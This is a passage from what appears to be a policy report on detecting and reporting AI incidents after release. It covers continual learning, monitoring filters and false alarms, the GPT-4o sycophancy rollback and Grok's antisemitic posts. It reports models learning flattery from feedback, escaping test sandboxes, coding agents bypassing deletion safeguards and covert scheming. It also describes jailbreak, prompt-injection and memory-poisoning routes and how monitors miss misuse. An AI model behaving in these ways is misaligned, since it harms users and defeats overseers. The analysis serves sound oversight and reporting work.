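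An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as w is below one third. At a weight of 0.2 it scores 0.74 against 0.66, and at 0.4 it scores 0.68 against 0.72. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore makes training push the model towards flattery, even though neither signal has changed and no user has attacked the system.

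OpenAI also saw cases in which a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Two people using the same weights that weekend may therefore have seen different degrees of sycophancy.

The episode would have been hard to investigate from logs that recorded only "GPT-4o". The update took two days to reach everyone. OpenAI then changed the standing instructions before gradually rolling the update back. Free users had the older model back before paying users did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Within six days, a person could have used the older model, the new model with its original instructions, or the new model with revised ones. During the changeovers, two people could have been using different models at the same time.

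OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively, and it gave too little detail about the changes in its release notes. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat personality problems as reasons to block a launch.

OpenAI could roll back the April update because it had kept a good earlier version. But the rollback also removed the update's fresher data and the changes meant to improve memory until OpenAI could release them separately.

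### How learning complicates an investigation

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot learned from thumbs-up ratings. Parents prefer a quick dose to a question about which strength of syrup they have, so the chatbot gradually stops asking. A child is hurt on Tuesday, and the hospital calls on Thursday. At one update every five hours, the developer has released about ten new versions by then. Staff who put the mother's question to Thursday's version may get a good answer and conclude that nothing is wrong.

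Developers of a system that keeps learning would struggle to say when a fault began. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a name like "GPT-4-0613" has a clear meaning, but a system that learns continuously has no natural boundary between versions. A fault can build up over many small updates. If each update made a chatbot 0.1 percentage points less likely to refuse dangerous requests, a test comparing each version with the previous one would almost certainly miss the change. After a month of updates every five hours, the refusal rate would have fallen by about 14 points. Developers therefore need to compare new versions with the one they originally approved, as well as with the previous one.

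The initiative describes how such a slide could happen without an attack. When a coding assistant refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. An assistant that learns from user satisfaction may come to give way whenever somebody pushes back. (Users can also corrupt feedback deliberately.)

The fault may also appear in behaviour unrelated to the feedback. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational personality made a model more likely to mention goblins. That change was harmless, but it suggests that investigators should look beyond the behaviour that users were rating.

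With shared weights, one group's feedback changes the answers everyone gets. Memory can also spread a fault if several copies of a system write to a common store. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses both routes. To find the affected families, the pharmacy would need to identify which versions had the fault and then everyone who asked about syrup while those versions were running, because searching for one bad page would no longer work.

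Rolling back a system that keeps learning is also a harder decision. If a fault began three weeks ago, restoring an earlier version also removes three weeks of improvements, possibly including fixes for other dangerous faults. And if the developer restores the old weights but leaves the same ratings and reward in place, the system will probably learn the fault again. The developer has to stop the learning, then restore an earlier version, then correct whatever the system was learning from. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose automatic circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a system starts to drift in ways its monitors can't predict.

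### Replaying an incident

To replay an incident on a learning system, staff load the weights that were in service at the time and switch off learning so that the replay can't change the model. As with any chatbot, they also restore everything else from the log and rerun the question many times.

If the fault appears, they can look for the version in which it started. They test a copy from halfway between a version known to be good and the faulty one, discard the half in which the fault can't have started, and repeat. With 4,320 hourly copies, this takes at most 13 steps if the fault stayed once it appeared. The feedback that went into the first bad version is then the obvious place to look for the cause.

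Without a copy of the weights, the developer could try to rebuild them by starting from an older copy and running the same updates again, but this might not work. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning systems may be chaotic, so that tiny early differences grow into large ones later. The rounding differences that make answers hard to reproduce can also affect training. A rebuilt version might therefore lack the original's fault.

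### The cost of saving the weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Saving a copy every hour for 180 days would produce 4,320 copies, or 8,640 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing them all would cost about $173,000 a month. A company that can run a trillion-weight model for the public can probably afford this, but it is a lot to spend on files that nobody will open unless something goes wrong.

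There are cheaper ways to do it.

| What the developer keeps for 180 days | Copies | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full weights every hour | 4,320 | 8.64 PB |
| Full weights every five hours | 864 | 1.73 PB |
| Full weights hourly for the last week, daily before that | 341 | 0.68 PB |
| One full copy, plus hourly copies of the 1% of weights that change | 4,321 | 0.09 PB |

If the system gets new weights only every five hours, hourly copies would mostly be duplicates, so saving each released version once loses nothing. Thinning out older copies saves more storage, but if an incident comes to light after a month, the version involved may be gone because only daily copies remain. The developer can reduce that risk by placing a legal hold on a version as soon as someone complains about it. The last option needs by far the least storage, but it works only if the developer designs the system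 to learn in a small, separate set of weights. It would not work for Composer, whose updates adjust all the weights.

Developers can also keep a digest, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which concerns AI agents in lending, proposes recording the model's digest with every decision. A digest takes up a few dozen bytes and can show that two customers got the same version, or that a saved copy is the right one. Developers can't use it to restore a version they have deleted.

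These calculations all assume that users share one set of weights. If a million users each had a personal set of 20 gigabytes, storing one copy of every set would take 20 petabytes. The developer would then have to limit itself to saving copies at intervals, or when a user or monitor flagged a problem.

### Rules on changes after release

The EU AI Act deals with changes to a system mainly through the term "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A system changed in this way needs a new assessment.

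Under Article 43, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, written after the EU amended the Act in 2026, treats this exception as still in force. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that the same amendments enacted the proposed delay to the high-risk duties, with start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

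If the pharmacy's chatbot were a high-risk medical device, its provider might document that the system will learn how to phrase its answers but never learn doses, and that learning stops if errors on a fixed set of questions exceed a set limit. Learning within those bounds would need no new assessment, but the chatbot would be outside them if it stopped asking about the strength of the syrup. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats any learned change in behaviour that the provider did not foresee and test as a possible substantial modification.

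The exception has a weakness because providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, as Schnurr (2026) observes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. A provider that describes a wide range of possible changes will need fewer new assessments later. For most of the listed uses, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, with no outside body involved. The company that benefits from wide bounds therefore also approves them, and they could end up too wide to restrict much.

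Even narrow bounds can miss harm in a connected system. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to decide, based on that score, how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its scores improve. But a given score now means something different, so the second system's alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed that system. A report about a missed alarm would need to state which version of the scoring system was in use, and another company supplies that system.

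Article 15 also requires providers to design high-risk systems that keep learning in a way that eliminates, or reduces as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a hiring system ranks men slightly higher than women, managers interview more men, the system learns from who got hired, and the gap widens. Providers must mitigate any feedback loops they can't prevent.

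None of these duties would have applied to the GPT-4o update. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, and Schnurr notes that such systems generally lack an initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. *Update Opacity* (2026) suggests that developers could adopt the Act's approach voluntarily for any system. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) finds that existing rules don't always specify how to handle changes that leave the weights alone, such as updates to prompts and document collections, and advises developers to record them anyway. This is good advice, because the pharmacy's error came from a search tool.

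California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models directly. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute doesn't say how much change is substantial, but large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. A developer that updates its model every five hours could set a sensible trigger, such as total change since the last report, or could treat each update as too small to count. The report must also give the model's release date, which is of little use for a model that changes this often.

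The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed approach. Congress gave it explicit authority over predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. A plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and install each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This resembles the EU exception, but the FDA always reviews the bounds before they take effect. The manufacturer must still report deaths and serious injuries, including any caused by a change the plan allowed.

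### Whether learning systems need their own reporting regime

The case for a separate regime is that existing rules assume a finished product. Wilf-Townsend argues that rules based on the computing power used in training, as in the EU and California, become less reliable if models gain abilities through use. Liability also becomes harder to assign. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, an insurance agent uses a learning tool for months and unintentionally causes it to discriminate against clients. The agent had no way of understanding the change, and the developer, who understood the technology, did not control what the tool learned.

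These problems are serious when deciding which models to regulate and who should pay for harm, but they are much weaker reasons for separate incident reports. The child in hospital is just as ill whether the chatbot learned its mistake after release or had it from the start, and her doctor can't tell which. If the two kinds of system had different forms, deadlines or authorities, people would have to find the cause of an incident before they knew how to report it. Companies would also have a reason to describe their products as the kind with lighter duties, and Cursor's could plausibly pass as either.

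The GPT-4o episode is further evidence against separate rules for the two kinds of system. The model's weights never changed during use, but the episode raised most of the same difficulties as a system that keeps learning, including several versions in a week, feedback from some users affecting everyone, and a rollback that discarded good changes. The EU already uses a single regime. Recital 155 of the AI Act describes monitoring after release as a way to catch risks from systems that keep learning, and also says that providers should have a system for reporting serious incidents.

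A better solution is to keep one reporting duty for both kinds of system and add a few questions. The developer of a learning system could state which version was in service, when its weights last changed, whether a copy was saved, whether other users received the same version and whether learning has stopped. Most of these questions are quick to answer for a system with frozen weights. Developers of learning systems do need one extra duty, to save the weights at set intervals and keep them for a minimum time. Otherwise, they may be unable to answer an authority's questions.

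Requiring the developer to save copies of a learning system's weights would work for systems that the developer runs on its own servers. If a customer runs a learning copy on its own machines, the developer may have neither the logs nor the current weights, and the customer may not know that the weights are changing. The law could require the customer to save copies, but a small insurance office, for example, is unlikely to do it well. Requiring the developer to build automatic saving into the software before selling it would be more practical.

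## How incidents come to light

Logs and saved weights are of little use until somebody suspects something has gone wrong. A developer's automatic filter can flag a problem within a second, but it is built to detect only the kinds of harm its designers anticipated. Users, journalists and courts take much longer, but they find problems nobody expected.

### Filters that act during a conversation

A filter scores how likely each message or answer is to be harmful and acts when the score passes a threshold. It may block the answer, pass the conversation to a safer model or alert a staff member.

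Many filters are language models that read the text. Checking every step of a long task this way is slow and expensive. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a cheaper filter at the company Reflection AI, which they describe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). At every token, the filter reads the model's activations, the internal signals that its network produces as it writes. They trained the filter to recognise people using the model for hacking. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. A lower threshold would catch more of them but interrupt more legitimate security work.

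How much misuse automated filters catch depends heavily on the type of misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested ready-made filter models with false alarms limited to 10%. When users split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the misuse and Qwen3Guard caught 69%. When the attack came through instructions hidden in material the system was reading, Llama Guard 4 caught only 49% and Qwen3Guard only 24%.

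Filters can also fail on subjects they are supposed to cover. OpenAI has seen ChatGPT let through content that it should have blocked, usually because the filter rated the content as less serious than it was. The pharmacy's filter instead failed because the wrong dose looked like ordinary health advice.

When a filter blocks something harmful, the developer gets a record of a near miss without extra work. However, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

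### Why most alarms are false

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the company's filters to medical tests for rare conditions. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Similarly, a filter that looks for a rare kind of chatbot conversation may flag more harmless conversations than concerning ones.

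Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. Suppose a developer checks 10 million replies with the same rate of unsafe help, using a filter that catches 93.1% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The filter would catch 344 of the 370 unsafe replies but also flag about 500,000 safe ones, so only about one in 1,450 flagged replies would be unsafe. The 93.1% and 5% rates come from the hacking filter, which Alfano and colleagues calibrated on deliberately difficult harmless sessions, so this is only an illustration.

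In general, if a share p of replies is unsafe, and the filter catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

| Safe replies wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 500,000 | 344 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 344 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 344 | 3.3% |
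| 0.01% | 1,000 | 344 | 26% |

The estimates in the lower rows are optimistic, because a threshold strict enough to produce so few false alarms would also miss more of the unsafe replies. Improving the catch rate barely helps, since a filter that caught all 370 unsafe replies would add only 26 real alarms to half a million false ones.

Developers often test filters on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. On such a test, 95% of this filter's flags would be correct. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety filter, warns that these tests reveal little about how many wrong flags a moderator will see when harm is rare. It therefore also estimates the share of flags that would be correct if 1%, 5% or 10% of messages were harmful. Even 1% is about 270 times the rate of unsafe self-harm replies from GPT-5.4.

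### Slower checks on flagged conversations

Half a million alarms are too many for people to read properly. At two minutes each, a reviewer working seven hours a day gets through 210, so reading them all would take about 2,400 people a full day. Developers therefore run a slower, more expensive automatic check on the conversations that the first filter flagged.

Suppose the second check passes on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 310 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so one alarm in 17 is now real, but another 34 real cases are missed. This calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same dark jokes, more false alarms will get through.

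People then read what is left, and they don't always agree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. There may also be too few readers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up.

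Some filters act without a second check. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now uses a live classifier to detect models that try to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This is sensible in a test, where a false alarm ends only one run. A developer has more reason to check first when a user is talking about suicide, because cutting them off could do serious harm.

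Outsiders rarely get to test how well a company's monitoring works. In October 2026 the evaluator METR said that a pilot exercise to stress-test OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

### Reviewing stored logs

Periodic reviews are meant to find faults that set off no alarm. *MATRI* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a chatbot for questions about maternal health. The team first removed duplicate messages and set aside greetings and thanks. Reviewers then looked for emergencies the chatbot might have missed, needless referrals, calculation errors and document retrieval failures. They noted recurring patterns and recommended changes. The team used the reviews to find faults, not to estimate how common they were, and did not treat the reviewers' risk labels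 as clinical judgments. A weekly review like this could have found the pharmacy's wrong dosing page before the girl fell ill.

ChatGPT handles so many conversations that an AI system has to do most of the reviewing. Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit on a sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, looking for types of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, and found none. They assumed that the audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times, so they could rule out any that occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. Misbehaviour slightly rarer than that could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

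Reviews of old records can also turn up serious events. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts for its July 2026 disclosure about its models' break-ins during testing. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic has since run automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal tests. The monitors found that models had used several faults in how staff had set up the sandboxes, but found no case where this had compromised an outside system.

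### What users and staff notice

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on who finds faults. It analyses hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services and an equal number in the company's other cloud services, recorded from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. Automatic monitors raised the rest.

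Most of these incidents were operational failures rather than harm to users. Among the severe cases that the researchers classified by hand, 49.8% involved slow or failing services and 35.7% were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. Monitors are much better suited to detecting outages than bad answers. One Microsoft monitor, for example, raises an alarm if more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. This helps explain why only 11.0% of monitors' alarms about generative AI were false, although the rate for other services was lower, at 3.8%.

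The 38.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people are the first to find a harmful answer. Chen and colleagues write that users often identify and report bad output, so the share for harmful answers may well be higher, but they give no separate figure. Their data are also old. Almost half the generative AI services were then still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Microsoft's monitoring has probably improved since.

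Staff resolved incidents faster when a monitor had raised them. This was partly because the alarm often came with diagnostic details and a link to a troubleshooting guide, which a customer complaint such as "it told me the wrong thing" does not include.

### Researchers, journalists and courts

Outside researchers report security flaws to developers and can also search for incidents that users have made public. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions that people had posted on X. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with its developer's or user's intentions, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In some, coding agents bypassed safeguards against deleting files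 and destroyed important ones.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Growing use of agents might explain much of it. Screenshots can be faked, unlike the share links that chatbots generate. The method is best at finding incidents involving people who post on X about AI. A programmer who loses a week's work may well share a screenshot, but someone who has become dependent on a chatbot probably won't.

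Journalists reach a wider public, and the main incident databases rely on them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that news favours novel and emotional stories, especially deaths, and that an incident can take months to enter a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that people report so few AI harms that a database's count is probably a lower bound for most of them, even if it counts some incidents too generously. The databases also don't reliably show how long a problem went unnoticed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, used the date of the database entry when the records did not say when the harm began.

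Legal proceedings sometimes expose mistakes that would otherwise stay private. Inland Fireworks, an Australian company, asked ChatGPT how to challenge a safety regulator's seizure of $80,000 worth of its fireworks. ChatGPT gave it the wrong email address, so the application it sent a day before the deadline never arrived. Commissioner Julian Arndt of the New South Wales Industrial Relations Commission refused to treat the application as valid or allow more time, according to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*. The company will lose the fireworks and probably have to pay more than $100,000 for their destruction. An ordinary filter would not flag an email address that looks normal. The mistake became public because the company had to explain to the tribunal why its application was late.

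### Internal detection and signs of compliance

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, asked whether companies that find their own incidents also follow better practices. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, kept relevant cases from 2020 to 2026, and removed malicious misuse, scams, copyright disputes and similar cases, which left 480 incidents. The organisations responsible had detected only 24 through their own monitoring. The other 456 came to light through users, journalists, researchers, regulators or lawsuits.

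The researchers then used automated keyword searches of the incident reports, along with other data in the records, to look for signs that the organisation had met various duties, including the EU AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after release. They classed 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as compliant or partially compliant with that duty, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

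I would not read much into the size of this gap.

Part of this result comes from the method. The coding treated the way an incident was detected as evidence of monitoring, so an incident that a company found internally was likely to score well almost by definition. The keyword searches also depended on what public reports mentioned. A company that monitored its system carefully looked the same in the study as one that did nothing if no journalist wrote about its monitoring.

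The word "compliant" is also misleading here because the AI Act became law only in 2024, its monitoring duty covers only high-risk systems, and most of the EU duties did not yet apply when these incidents happened. Missing evidence therefore does not prove that anyone broke the law.

Mumtaz and colleagues found that when an AI failure becomes public, the available reports seldom contain any sign that the company was watching for it. They note that the database probably misses incidents that companies find and fix quietly, so the study doesn't show that companies detect only 5% of their incidents. They also acknowledge that 24 incidents is a small group and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

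### Harms that build up slowly

Automatic checks work best when a single answer contains the harm. They work less well for emotional dependence, which develops over months of conversations that may each look harmless. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Developers can count replies that openly encourage dependence. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 of these per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 but found 32.1, up from 12.6 for GPT-5.2. Their automatic graders judged only the last reply in each conversation. The count shows that the model's behaviour got worse, but it can't be used to identify which users were worse off.

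Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening for six months. A filter scores each conversation for signs of dependence. A typical user scores 0.05 and the alarm goes off at 0.80, so he never triggers it with scores of about 0.30. His six-month average would stand out, but to calculate it the developer would have to keep a linked record of his emotional life. Even then, the developer wouldn't know whether he had stopped seeing his friends because of the chatbot or had turned to the chatbot because his friends had moved away.

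OpenAI has tested safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. The company calls recognising them a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs can be subtle and spread across many messages. The work so far covers self-harm and harm to others but not dependence.

Slow misinformation is hard to detect because the answers look plausible and the harm is spread across many people. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people the wrong deadline for a tax form, and each pays a £100 penalty months later. A filter could have caught the error only by checking the date against a reliable source. The total loss is £100,000, but each person sees only a small fine and may blame themselves. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some diffuse harms like this can be detected only through reports from the people affected.

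### What a complaint channel needs

Many developers make it easier to report a security flaw than an injury. Of the 11 companies whose safety frameworks Sidhu and colleagues surveyed, eight clearly describe rewards for people who find security flaws, but only six clearly describe a channel for reporting problems. The others may have feedback buttons in their products, but a thumbs-down records only that somebody disliked an answer, and people who are becoming dependent on a chatbot may like its answers. Their relatives are more likely to complain, so the channel has to accept reports from people without an account. The doctor who treated the girl in the pharmacy case would also need to be able to report without one.

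A complaint form should ask what the chatbot said, what the person did as a result and what happened next. Most people can't name the model version or explain what went wrong technically, but the software can attach the version and request number if the person files the complaint from within the conversation. Sidhu and colleagues propose that formal incident reports mark each fact as known, estimated or unknown. This would suit complaints too, since someone describing six months of growing dependence can't give an exact start date.

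A complaint should immediately trigger a legal hold on the conversation. People need a way to upload their own copy of the conversation when harm surfaces after the logs have expired. They also need a reference number so that they can add to the complaint if the harm gets worse.

Staff then have to group complaints by subject as well as by severity, because a diffuse harm may produce only minor complaints. Suppose one in 500 people given a wrong tax deadline by a chatbot complains, and staff investigate a subject once they have three complaints about it. With 1,000 people affected, the chance of reaching three is about 32%. Now suppose those people are split evenly among ten companies' chatbots, all built on the same model. If each company counts only its own complaints, the chance that any of them reaches three is about 1%. Deployers therefore need to pass complaints on to the developer,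 including those that look minor.

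## When users manipulate a released system

Some complaints concern answers that someone manipulated the system into giving. A man might talk a pharmacy's chatbot out of its caution about medicines and post the result as a joke. Nobody is hurt, but the same weakness could put a child in hospital the next week. How the manipulation reached the model partly determines whether either event counts as an incident and who is responsible for it.

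### Four routes

The man used his own messages, which makes this a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page or email that the system reads while doing an honest user's task. An attacker can also insert a false entry into the memory that a system keeps about a user. A group of people can post material or press feedback buttons to change the answers that others receive.

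| Route | Who can be harmed | How long the effect lasts | Evidence that remains | When it deserves a report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's own messages | The user, or anyone the user targets with the output | Usually one conversation, though the technique can spread | The conversation log | Someone came to harm, or the technique reliably unlocks something dangerous |
| Hidden text | The user, and people whose data or money the system can reach | Until someone removes the text or blocks the source | A saved copy of the page or email | The system acted on the text, or other users' systems probably read it too |
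| Altered memory | The user, or everyone if copies of the system share a memory | Every conversation until someone deletes the entry | The entry, with the date and source of the change | The entry led to harm, or other users may have the same one |
| Coordinated posts or feedback | People who took no part | Until the posts drop out of use, or longer if feedback has changed the weights | The posts, ratings and account records, and saved weights | The system's answers to other people changed |

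Jailbreaks are the easiest kind of user manipulation to investigate because the whole attack is usually in one log. Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, partly to study jailbreaks. The company says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this policy caused real difficulties with customers.

Keeping logs for thirty days may not be long enough when someone has altered a system's memory. Suppose a web page plants the entry "daughter takes the ordinary syrup" in October, and the mother asks about a dose in December. The December log shows the false entry, but the log of the conversation that created it has expired. Unless the memory records each entry's source, the developer can't tell whether the mother typed it, the system misunderstood her, or an outsider put it there.

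Coordinated manipulation is even harder to recognise, because each post or rating can look ordinary. Developers can also easily allege it, as Microsoft did after the Tay chatbot incident.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People on Musk's social network X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies publicly, so an answer that one person provokes may reach thousands of others.

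On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. The company changed Grok's published standing instructions over that weekend, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). The new text told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the instructions also required such claims to be well substantiated.

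A separate change went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company had updated code upstream of Grok, and the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts.

A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg claimed that children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas were "future fascists". Grok responded with posts about Jewish surnames and a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. Another user asked why, and Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler". Users had clearly provoked some of these replies, but Engadget notes that others contained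 Nazi references without any prompting.

xAI's staff ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed, and traced the behaviour to three of the old instructions. These were to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend the politically correct; to reflect the tone, context and language of the post Grok was answering; and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI found that these instructions led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values", and to follow earlier posts in a thread even when they contained hate speech. A hostile user could therefore get a hateful reply just by writing a hateful post.

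The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on Tuesday in California. xAI says it noticed the bad replies that morning and began investigating immediately. If it meant morning in California, the old instructions stayed in use for at least three hours after staff saw the problem.

xAI's explanation changed over the week. On Tuesday evening Grok's account posted that the company was removing the posts, and credited X's millions of users with helping it to identify problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. Late on Friday the company apologised and blamed its own update. Musk's version was not false, since users did bait Grok, but someone who read only that would have concluded that the fault lay mostly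 with them.

Friday's disclosure was fairly good. It gave the time and duration of the update and the wording of the three instructions, and xAI said it was publishing the new ones. But it didn't include the number of posts, the number of people they named or any results from the experiments. It also left the role of the weekend's instruction unclear. NPR reported that xAI had removed that instruction on Tuesday and that outside experts suspected it had contributed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the revised instructions again encouraged politically incorrect claims, this time if empirical evidence supported them. It also pointed out that xAI had disclosed little about Grok's training data or how it shaped the model's behaviour.

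The posts also affected a newer model, Grok 4, which xAI released on Wednesday, even though the company had removed the faulty instructions that produced them. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the viral meme in which Grok called itself MechaHitler, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*.

Grok had also failed in May, when it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to prevent employees from changing them without review. The July fault came from upstream code, which that review may not have covered.

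### Is provoked output the user's act?

Developers can argue that their incident records should leave out harmful output that a user obtained by deliberately defeating the safeguards. They would say the user is responsible for that output, because the system normally refuses such requests, the terms of use forbid them, and the developer could not have foreseen the user's method.

This argument depends on the user having controlled the output, which OpenAI claimed in a copyright case in Munich. GEMA, a German society that represents songwriters, sued because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of song lyrics. OpenAI answered that the lyrics could not have appeared without a user's input, but the court held the company responsible, Euronews (2025) reported. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges accepted that a developer could lose control to a user who "provoked" an output,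 but found that the simple prompts in this case had not done so. A copyright ruling doesn't settle what counts as a safety incident, but the distinction between asking and provoking is useful for cases such as Grok's in July 2025, when many users had only asked.

Foreseeability is a weaker basis for the argument. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its flattery and safety. OpenAI replied in a court filing that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its filters, and that ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of support more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The filing also listed "unforeseeable use" among the causes of the death, PC Gamer reported. Yet OpenAI's policies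 specifically prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, which strongly suggests that the company had foreseen such use.

Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it expects people to find some. The company can therefore foresee jailbreaks, even though it can't predict each technique. The EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" along with those of normal use.

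The argument that an output is not an incident because a user provoked it is strongest when that user is the one harmed. When someone hides instructions in text that the system reads, the victim is an honest user who did not write them. Grok's posts insulted people with Jewish surnames who had not prompted it, and the women whose photographs users had Grok sexualise in January 2026 had no part in those requests either. It would be strange to tell these people that no incident had occurred because someone else requested the output.

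Repeated attempts further weaken the argument. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts that use a known technique. If 10,000 people try once each, about 100 will succeed. One person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Users are responsible for their attempts, but the 1% failure rate is a property of the system, and only the developer can lower it. After 100 successes, the developer can't plausibly call the technique unexpected.

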